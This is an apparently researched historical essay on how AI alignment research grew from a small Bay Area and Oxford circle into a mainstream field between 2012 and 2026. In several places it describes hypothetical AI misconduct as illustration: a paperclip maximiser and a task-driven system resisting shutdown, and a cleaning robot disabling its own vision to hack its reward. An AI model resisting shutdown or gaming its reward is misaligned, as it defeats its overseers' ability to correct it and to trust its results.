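# How the AI alignment research community grew beyond its founding circle, 2012 to 2026

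## The founding circle and its concern around 2012

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent serious harm from AI. In 2012 at most a few dozen people worked on alignment, nearly all of them in a small network of writers, philosophers and donors around the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. By 2026 the subject had spread to the main machine-learning conferences, government institutes and street protests. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper on the place of human research in AI safety and ethics, still traces the field's intellectual roots to two members of that network, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom.

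### The problem and the case for starting early

Yudkowsky gave an example of misalignment in October 2013, in a discussion whose transcript became Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). In his example, programmers want an AI system to make people happy, and the only means it has is to make them smile. In thousands of trials, people smile and are happy. Later the system becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and, without malfunctioning, covers its surroundings with smiley faces. It can tell a happy person from a drawing, but its goal was always smiles. The programmers could not see this during the trials because aiming for smiles led to the same behaviour as aiming for happiness.

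With a weak system this is a nuisance, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought it could be fatal with a system much more capable than people. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) sets out Bostrom's reasons. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine would not acquire kinder aims merely by becoming cleverer. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, since both help it achieve the goal. Bostrom's stock illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because fewer paperclips would be made if it were off.

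The concern predated the founding circle by decades. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion."

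The circle added a moral argument for working on the problem at once. Bostrom had written since the early 2000s about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he assumed that the value of the future is the sum of the good in all the lives it contains, and he noted how many lives the reachable universe could support. On that assumption, even a long delay in settling space loses little value compared with extinction. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, then raising the probability that humanity survives by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. The view that improving the far future is a key moral priority later became known as longtermism.

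Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, arrived at a similar concern through different reasoning. Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed its ideas in Oxford. In his early work on health in poor countries, Ord found that some programmes did so much more good per pound than others that a careless donor could lose 99% of the possible benefit. Comparing problems in the same way favours one with enormous stakes and almost nobody working on it.

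Neither argument requires that dangerous AI be close. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the circle's expectation in 2012 as some chance of vastly superhuman AI within 20 to 100 years. Two further beliefs in the 2013 conversation supported starting so early. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, compared safe AI to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about its behaviour. He also thought that nobody else would do the technical work. In an exchange with Karnofsky, the donor and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn acknowledged that the value of safety tools was hard to assess because of the "unknown gap" before anyone might need them (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011).

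In a 2011 interview, Karnofsky rejected arguments based on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains, and the institute's staff agreed with him. They thought catastrophe was the likely result of carelessness. In Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *Conversation on existential risk*, Karnofsky preferred to speak of "global catastrophic risks" and resisted drawing a sharp line between those and existential ones.

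### The institutions and their money

The older of the two main organisations was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named after a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, according to an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Leo (2022). Its first purpose was to build safe advanced AI. Burden writes that it later turned from building such systems to the safety problems they would pose, but the institute's own statements suggest that it still aimed to build one. In notes from an interview by Karnofsky (2011), staff described their work as groundwork for a project to build a "friendly" AI, the circle's term for an aligned one. They said the project might some day cost several million dollars a year.

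According to the same notes, total spending was about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the technology investor Peter Thiel.

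Much of the early work was finding people. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Vassar began to build a community in New York in 2006 and 2007, and later worked with Salamon and Carl Shulman to launch the fellows programme that did the same in the Bay Area. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference. Its online home was LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog begun in Oxford in 2006. The community used LessWrong to discuss ideas, publish work and recruit people. The forum's shared reading was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality.

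In late 2012 the institute decided that it had recruited enough people and would turn to research. Its fundraising appeal, *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (MIRI, 2012), described the previous twelve years as spent largely on building a movement. It had sold the Summit to Singularity University and passed its rationality training to a new charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The sale required a new name to avoid confusion with the buyer, and the institute deliberately chose a bland one because, as MIRI (2013) reported in its announcement, researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

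The institute's money still came from individuals. Eight people provided the $115,000 for the matching appeal, and one of them, the Google employee Mihály Bárász, had attended the institute's research workshop a month earlier. From March 2013 to February 2014 the institute took in about $1.66 million, based on the figures in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $525,000 in the currency XRP, Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn gave $100,000, together more than half of the total. The institute received no grants except free advertising from Google.

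Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with funds from the technology writer James Martin. On its web page, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), after it closed, and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He puts Martin's initial funding at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or under £200,000 a year. The institute had money troubles, and in its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director. They wrote on the ethics of human enhancement partly because the European Union would pay for it, and used the project as cover for working on questions they cared about more.

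AI became a main subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and was published as *Superintelligence* in 2014. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical safety researchers. A related group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, started in Cambridge in 2012.

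Later accounts, including *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), describe effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field. Around 2012, its influence came more through ideas than money. GiveWell, whose audience kept asking about the Singularity Institute, declined to recommend it. Karnofsky had written on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. Two years later he explained his reasons at length on LessWrong. He saw few impressive achievements and too little published research per person, and he found no good evidence for the staff's belief in their own superior rationality. He also pointed to a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints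 were generally either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing.

### What they worked on

The circle had no advanced AI to study, so it worked with the tools of philosophy and mathematical logic. One subject was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Software makes old puzzles in that field practical, because anyone can copy a program. If two copies of a program play a game against each other, both will make the same decision, but a theory that treats the opponent's move as fixed may lead each to betray the other. Under Yudkowsky's answer, timeless decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the computation that all its copies share.

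Goal stability was a more central concern. The institute's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that one of their main questions was how to build something that can keep rewriting its own code while its overall goal stays constant. A cautious program would adopt a new version of itself only after proving that the new version will keep to the goal, which requires showing that the new version's reasoning is reliable. But Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that no consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a program cannot use this kind of proof to establish the reliability of a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

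The institute's first research workshop, held from 11 to 18 November 2012, addressed this area. MIRI (2013) lists the participants as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff. They looked for a way around a related limit, that a formal system cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their idea was to replace truth with probability. A system can hold beliefs about its own beliefs that are accurate to within any margin, however small, provided that perfect precision is not required. The four estimated that they had made one to three papers' worth of progress that week.

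Years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed giving a powerful AI the goal of "coherent extrapolated volition", which meant doing what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes then agreed. Burden calls this a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and by 2013 Yudkowsky had set it aside as too difficult for the time being. Researchers at Oxford were more interested in forecasting. Bostrom had estimated in 1997 that computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI sometime between 2004 and 2024, and the institute began asking experts for their own estimates.

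Little of this appeared where machine-learning researchers would see it. By the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute had by its own count produced more than 30 research papers and dozens of research articles on LessWrong. It had more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all earlier years combined, but only if the count includes some that publishers had delayed until 2013. Bostrom's 2012 paper on the goals of advanced AI came out in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal. Other work appeared at a small conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people in all areas. At the December 2012 conference in Oxford, the institute gave a prize to Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, for a paper on unintended AI behaviours (the university's Space Science and Engineering Center, *Bill Hibbard Awarded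 Turing Prize*).

### Why machine learning paid little attention

In 2012 most AI systems did one narrow thing, often badly. That autumn a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections, won the ImageNet photograph-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks soon dominated the field, but a program that labelled photographs did not make people worry about an AI catastrophe. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as moving fast at all.

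In 2011, Karnofsky urged the institute to prove itself with patents or useful products such as speech recognition. Its staff answered that releasing general knowledge about how to build AGI could be dangerous. This caution followed from their beliefs, but it also deprived them of the usual ways for outsiders to earn engineers' respect. Karnofsky observed that the more famous experts mostly ignored the institute's arguments. Many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few endorsed the mission.

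Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, also raised three substantive objections. First, he argued that any proof that an all-powerful machine was safe would probably contain an error, as security proofs in cryptography often do. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the best minds had checked the proof. Second, he thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, a tool, works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would go on to drive the car. Karnofsky expected that AI could remain a tool and help to make later systems safe. Third, he doubted the sudden jump to AGI on which the scenario relied. He thought it more likely that intermediate technology would change the problem so much that theory written in 2012 would be useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing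 Facebook before the Internet.

People who raised the first of these objections accepted the danger and disputed only the remedy. The third is a stronger objection to starting decades early, and it is the one a working machine-learning researcher was most likely to share.

The circle had some contact with industry. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke at the Oxford institute's conference in January 2011. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AGI developer at Google, as telling colleagues that they should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. The fullest record of the two cultures arguing is the October 2013 conversation, in which Karnofsky brought Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

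Their first disagreement was about method. Yudkowsky held that a thousand successful tests predict the next result only if circumstances stay the same, and that a system that surpasses its makers changes them. He therefore wanted something like proof at the core of any system able to modify itself. Steinhardt thought the complexity of real systems was a reason to rely less on proof and more on statistics. Muehlhauser expected the quickest route to AGI to be some "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. MIRI neglected machine learning because it doubted that anyone could make the resulting system safe afterwards, not because it thought the method would fail.

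Steinhardt and Amodei also disliked the smiley-face example. They thought an AI with so crude a goal would be badly built, and suspected that such a brittle system would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that a machine's false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, but a machine that predicts perfectly can still have the wrong goal, and nothing would correct that. No experiment in 2013 could have settled the disagreement, because nobody had built the machines they were discussing. Steinhardt did accept that specifying the right goal was a real problem, but thought companies would have every incentive to solve it well before AI surpassed people. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt said he did not know of anyone, then mentioned some research on inferring drivers' goals from their steering.

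## How machine-learning researchers came to the subject

On 9 August 2013, two months before Karnofsky's conversation with Yudkowsky and Steinhardt, Stuart Russell put the founding circle's question to his own profession. Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) described the conference as the field's main international gathering. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell quoted I. J. Good on ultraintelligent machines and wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event". He then asked what the best and worst reachable cases were, and whether the solutions were technical or social.

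The panellists included Anders Sandberg from the Oxford institute, Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson. Later that month, Bryson wrote down what she remembered in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013). The panel took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last research talk, and several panellists had wondered whether anyone would turn up, but the hall was full. They argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist said that past disasters had wiped out only some groups, and Bryson answered that groups are getting bigger. Russell wanted AI researchers to organise, as scientists had over biological weapons. Thrun was extremely optimistic. Bryson came away thinking that the attendees, mostly engineers, cared about the topic.

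David Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, describes how he entered the field in a 2026 memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. He believes he was the second person ever to enter AI largely out of fear of human extinction. In late 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had just won the ImageNet contest, and he cut his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI from a century or more to a couple of decades. He went to Montreal to study deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, under Yoshua Bengio. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that they mostly had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy.

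Krueger's memoir describes four stages: unawareness, hostility, polite indifference and interest. The full hall in Beijing suggests that unawareness was more typical of his laboratory than of AI as a whole. Only a handful of groups then worked on deep learning, and Krueger recalls that people in them dismissed Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI. His memory is also wrong in places. He first wrote that Russell began to speak out within about a year of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then corrected himself in the next instalment after finding the 2013 panel. He told a reader that he was writing his daily posts of that period in one or two hours each, on top of a full-time job at Evitable, his organisation. He also writes as a campaigner who wants readers to share his alarm. His memoir is therefore most useful where it can be checked against a document from the time.

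### The public argument of 2014 and 2015

In spring 2014 Russell took his message to newspaper readers in an article for The Independent, written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* was prompted by a Hollywood film and reused the line about the last event in history. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but its long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". They added that little serious research on this took place outside four non-profit institutes, including the ones in Oxford and Berkeley.

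*Superintelligence* came out that summer and sold far better than dry philosophy usually does. The press covered Bostrom's argument in simplified form, and Krueger recalls that virtually every AI researcher found the coverage annoying and ignorant. He thinks the annoyance was useful, since his colleagues would happily have ignored the subject and engaged with it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

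The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation co-founded by Tegmark and Tallinn, tried to bring the two sides together at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It invited about 80 people and kept the press out. The programme, preserved in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), mixed the circle's concerns with more conventional ones. It included sessions on jobs and on legal liability for driverless cars. Another session was on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", with Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among the speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel. The organising committee included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before.

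The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January. The total later passed 5,000. In *2015*, a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. Conn was describing her own employer's success. Signing also committed researchers to very little, since hardly anyone in AI opposes making it robust and beneficial.

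The grants that followed are better evidence of interest, because applying for one takes work. Musk gave $10 million for a research programme. The institute received nearly 300 applications, and on 1 July it announced awards worth $7 million to 37 teams, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy. The awards came to more than four times what MIRI had raised in its 2013 financial year. Some applicants surely applied for the money, but they were willing to attach their names to the subject.

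The letter started an argument in Bengio's research group in Montreal. Bengio had gone on Radio-Canada to play down the worries raised by *Superintelligence*, and he sent the group a link to the broadcast along with an article criticising the letter. Krueger recalls him saying that people read too much science fiction. Krueger replied to the whole list, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In his first email, which he reprints, Krueger complained that the research agenda attached to the letter lacked urgency, "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He also predicted that the study of these risks was becoming a reputable scientific field.

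Two of the best-known objections from these years came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. Ng said that fearing such machines was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", because the problem might come up one day but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Hawking and his co-authors had already argued that if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply wait. But this argument works only for someone who already accepts that the machines could arrive in a few decades, which Ng doubted. Bengio, who leaned towards Ng's side in 2015, later gave a better reply. He argued that societies prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, and that governments are slow enough to need a head start. He also faced the objection that nobody could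 have written rules for aeroplane safety before the Wright brothers. He answered in 2023 that AI was well past that stage, though this does not settle whether Ng was wrong in 2015.

LeCun's objection would apply even if advanced AI were close. He has argued that people seek power because evolution gave them the drives of a social animal, and that a machine would have no such drives unless someone built them in. The agenda attached to the open letter contained a reply, which Krueger quoted to his colleagues. It was the circle's familiar argument that a system with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it could not then finish the task. Krueger granted in the same email that nobody had proved AI systems would behave this way by default, and the agenda said it might be possible to design systems that do not. The reply therefore makes the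 danger plausible without showing that it is likely. LeCun did support some warnings about AI, and in the summer of 2015 he signed an open letter against autonomous weapons.

### Workshops, a university centre and company teams

By 2016, Krueger recalls, people were mostly polite instead of mocking. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe some work on computer vision. He felt like a member of a cult whose beliefs people were too polite to discuss.

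Krueger dates the first safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference to 2016. That June, the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York hosted a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked in the past will keep working when its inputs change. Yudkowsky had pressed him with a similar doubt about testing in 2013, but Steinhardt's examples were driverless cars and surgical assistants. Although two of the six organisers worked at MIRI, the call does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Years later, Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his career. The call's wording is consistent with that, but it may also reflect Steinhardt's own concern with reliability.

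A second edition, with 29 papers, followed in December at NIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. CSER co-sponsored it and was open about wanting to embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, found that most of the conference's work relevant to long-term safety concerned inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone wants by watching what they do. Steinhardt had mentioned this line of research to Yudkowsky in 2013. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues had a new version in which the person knows that the robot is trying to learn and so teaches it, for instance by showing it how to make coffee instead of just making coffee in front of it. Programmers then don't have to write down the right goal in advance, which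 was the step that went wrong in the smiley-face example. Krakovna liked the approach but wished for more variety.

Companies had begun to publish too. That summer researchers at DeepMind and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied how to interrupt a learning system without unintended consequences. Google's Brain team and several co-authors then published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical research problems. The Future of Life Institute (2016) was delighted to see industry taking the lead. Russell got a permanent base the same year, when Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The funder reasoned in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that an academic centre would help establish safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter.

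By June 2017 DeepMind had a technical AI safety team. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) mentioned the team when announcing joint work with OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk and others had founded as a non-profit at the end of 2015. Their method was for tasks for which nobody can write down a good scoring rule. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and its predictions are used as the score for training the system. Two and a half years later Jan Leike led one of three teams in DeepMind's technical AGI group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

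These efforts were still small. After NIPS 2017, Krakovna (2018) judged in *Deep Safety* that near-term safety, including fairness and security, had become mainstream, while long-term safety was slowly getting there. A 2019 safety workshop at ICLR, another big conference, was meant to bring the near-term and long-term communities together. It drew about 100 people, which the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) called a pretty good turnout. By comparison, NIPS had attracted almost 6,000 people in 2016.

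### The GPT-3 explanation

Krueger argues that alignment grew from a niche into a major research topic because its methods turned out to be useful for large language models, not because researchers were curious about it or feared extinction. He had always found it odd that so few AI researchers wanted to work on alignment for its own sake, since it offered the kind of deep, unsolved problem that scientists usually love.

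Krueger's explanation, laid out most clearly in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), starts with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 learned only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from the internet. It could translate, but it did not reliably follow an instruction to translate. A user who wanted the French for "apple" got better results by typing a short list of fruits with their French names, ending with "Apple" and an arrow, which the model would complete with "Pomme". Krueger writes that with enough clever prompting of this kind, a user could get GPT-3 to do basically everything that ChatGPT did later.

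GPT-3 showed that making a system more capable and getting it to use its abilities as asked were separate problems. They had been hard to tell apart in weaker systems, because when such a system failed to do what its user wanted, the obvious diagnosis was that it was not good enough yet. GPT-3 plainly had the ability and still did not do as it was told. Getting a system to use its abilities as asked is what the founding circle had meant by alignment, or at least resembles it.

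The remedy came out of safety research. OpenAI, which Leike had since joined, trained a version called InstructGPT on people's judgements of its answers, much as he and his colleagues had trained their earlier systems. The model learned to predict which response a person would prefer and to give that one. In January, Fortune (2022) reported that InstructGPT produced unwanted responses so much less often than GPT-3 that OpenAI had made it the default for all its customers. Leike told the magazine that the alignment problem was not solved. InstructGPT still sometimes failed to follow instructions or produced something toxic, and because it followed instructions so well, users who wanted racist output could get it more easily.

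Records from the time support the early steps of Krueger's explanation, since a method from the safety teams went into a commercial product within two years of GPT-3's release. The last step, that this drew other researchers to alignment, rests mainly on his own observations. He remembers students at every conference who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time, as professors had once called deep learning. He recalls that the problems he had worked on for years were then, almost overnight, treated as central rather than as nonsense. Some people were interested before any such product existed. Hundreds applied for safety grants in 2015, and DeepMind had a safety team three years before GPT-3. But these groups were small enough to be consistent with his claim, which is about most of the field.

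Getting GPT-3 to translate on request may not be the problem that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Teaching a program by giving it examples of good answers is ordinary machine learning. GPT-3 arguably even weakened the older case for alarm. The founding circle had feared that human wishes were too complicated for anyone to write down, but GPT-3 had picked up a good deal about them just by reading. Krueger accepts part of this. He distinguishes getting a model to do what people want from getting it to *want* to do what they want, and thinks that most newcomers worked only on the first. They typically came to see alignment as an obvious problem, but not a threat to humanity's existence. If he is right, the field grew quickly in these years by taking in people who did not share its founders' main concern.

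### Researchers who became afraid

Krueger describes a second change in 2021 and 2022, when professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had came to him worried about human extinction and asked what to do. He heads this part of his account with the claim that existential risk became mainstream among AI researchers in 2022. But Krueger (2023) asked in *Facing ai extinction*, a comment for New Scientist that April, why so many AI researchers still dismissed the danger. Both could be true if his colleagues told him in private what they would not say in public, and he does recall people dropping hints to see how he would react. But because everyone knew he was worried about extinction, colleagues who shared the worry would come to him first, and he could easily have overestimated how many there were.

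Other researchers say they changed their minds for reasons other than those in the GPT-3 story. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio responds to the argument that it is a waste of time to prepare for machines nobody yet understands by saying, "I used to think exactly like this". He had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten that estimate to between 5 and 20.

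Bengio also sets out how the forecast feeds into the danger. He asks for four probabilities. *P*(A) is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. Given that, *P*(B) is the chance that someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic, and *P*(C) the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *P*(D) is the chance that existing defences hold anyway. The risk is then roughly

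*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Someone who gives even odds to each of A, B, C and D gets a risk of about 19%. Someone who agrees on B, C and D but gives A only a 5% chance gets about 2%. A person can therefore go from relaxed to alarmed by deciding that the machines are coming sooner, without changing their views on human malice or the difficulty of alignment. Bengio reports roughly this change in his own thinking.

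Hinton had also played down the danger in the years after *Superintelligence*. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely, and AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) quoted his reason for alarm: "These things are getting smarter than us." Part of his argument, which Bengio repeats, is that digital minds have a built-in advantage over biological ones. Many copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging trillions of numbers, while people share knowledge through language at a few bits per second. On this view, a machine that learns less efficiently than a person from each example could still come to know far more.

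Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine-learning systems, was a sceptic for longer. When OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco in 2019 to discuss the implications of GPT-2, he attended on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), written in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, he concludes that he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons. He writes that the model was harmless because it was incompetent, and that the people he argued with were right to worry about what would come next.

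Carlini worries most about harms well short of extinction. To write a convincing fraudulent email, a criminal has to spend hours or days researching the victim, so only rich targets are worth the trouble. A language model can do this research on everyone at almost no cost. It can also replace the human watchers that surveillance has always needed, who must be paid and may have scruples. He regards extinction as further along the same scale, and dependent on more capable models than he has in mind. Two years earlier, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another machine-learning researcher, had drawn up a similarly broad list in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023). It included loss of human control, targeted manipulation, mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power, but he still expected AI to do far more good than harm.

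None of these men mentions the commercial value of alignment as a reason for worrying. Language models changed their minds, as in Krueger's story, but for a different reason. Bengio and Hinton were frightened by how capable the models had become, whereas the GPT-3 explanation is about models that did not follow instructions. I expect there were both kinds of newcomer, but first-hand accounts are a poor guide to how many there were of each. People who come to fear for humanity write essays about it, while a researcher who took up preference training in 2022 because it improved a product had no such change of mind to write about. The essays are therefore weak evidence against Krueger's claim about the majority, though they do show that it leaves out some of the field's most influential recruits.

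### The 2023 statement

In the spring of 2023, people could still laugh at the idea that AI might cause human extinction. Krueger opened his New Scientist piece with a White House briefing where the press secretary could not keep a straight face when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Many researchers had by then signed a letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, but signing it meant endorsing a particular policy. Krueger wanted a statement that people could sign if they agreed about the danger, even if they agreed on nothing else. He told the Canadian committee that he initiated what became the Statement on AI Risk.

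On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the first signatories listed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had argued with Yudkowsky ten years before, signed as the heads of their companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions Russell and Norvig, researchers who wrote the standard textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning, and AI professors from Chinese universities. None of the leaders of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers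 had.

The statement's brevity made it easy to sign, but also makes the signatures hard to interpret. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the statement did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do so. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and had second thoughts within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he still thought catastrophic risk deserved attention, but he expected people to see new dangers coming long before they arrived, and told himself to stop signing group statements. A signature like his shows that the signer took AI risk seriously, but not that he expected extinction or thought alignment was the answer.

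The organisers mainly hoped to make the subject respectable. In *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), their announcement to the safety community, they wrote of widening the range of opinions that people could voice in public. There are signs that this happened. When reporters raised the question at the White House again that week, nobody laughed, according to the newsletter *AI #14* (2023). In October a large group of academics co-wrote a paper, *Managing AI Risks* (2023), including Dawn Song and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Gillian Hadfield of Toronto, and Krueger. Co-writing a paper is a bigger commitment than signing a one-sentence statement, and several of these people had made their names in other parts of machine learning or outside it.

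It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused, because GPT-4 had come out in March and Hinton had left Google weeks before the statement appeared. Bengio, by his own account, was already convinced. The statement probably helped most those researchers who shared the worry but kept quiet about it, since it is difficult to call a concern unscientific when the two most cited computer scientists in the world have endorsed it. Krueger remembers 2023 as a "watershed moment" and also as the year AI companies started to become extremely powerful. In his view, their power made the technology harder to regulate just as his colleagues had begun to agree with him.

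## How the words "safety" and "alignment" changed

The signatories of the 2023 statement agreed on one sentence, but many of them would have defined "AI safety" and "alignment" differently from one another. Both terms changed meaning as machine-learning researchers adopted them. The change is easiest to trace from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper six researchers published in June 2016.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

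Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Paul Christiano had attended MIRI's first workshop. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

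- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
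- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that worked in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

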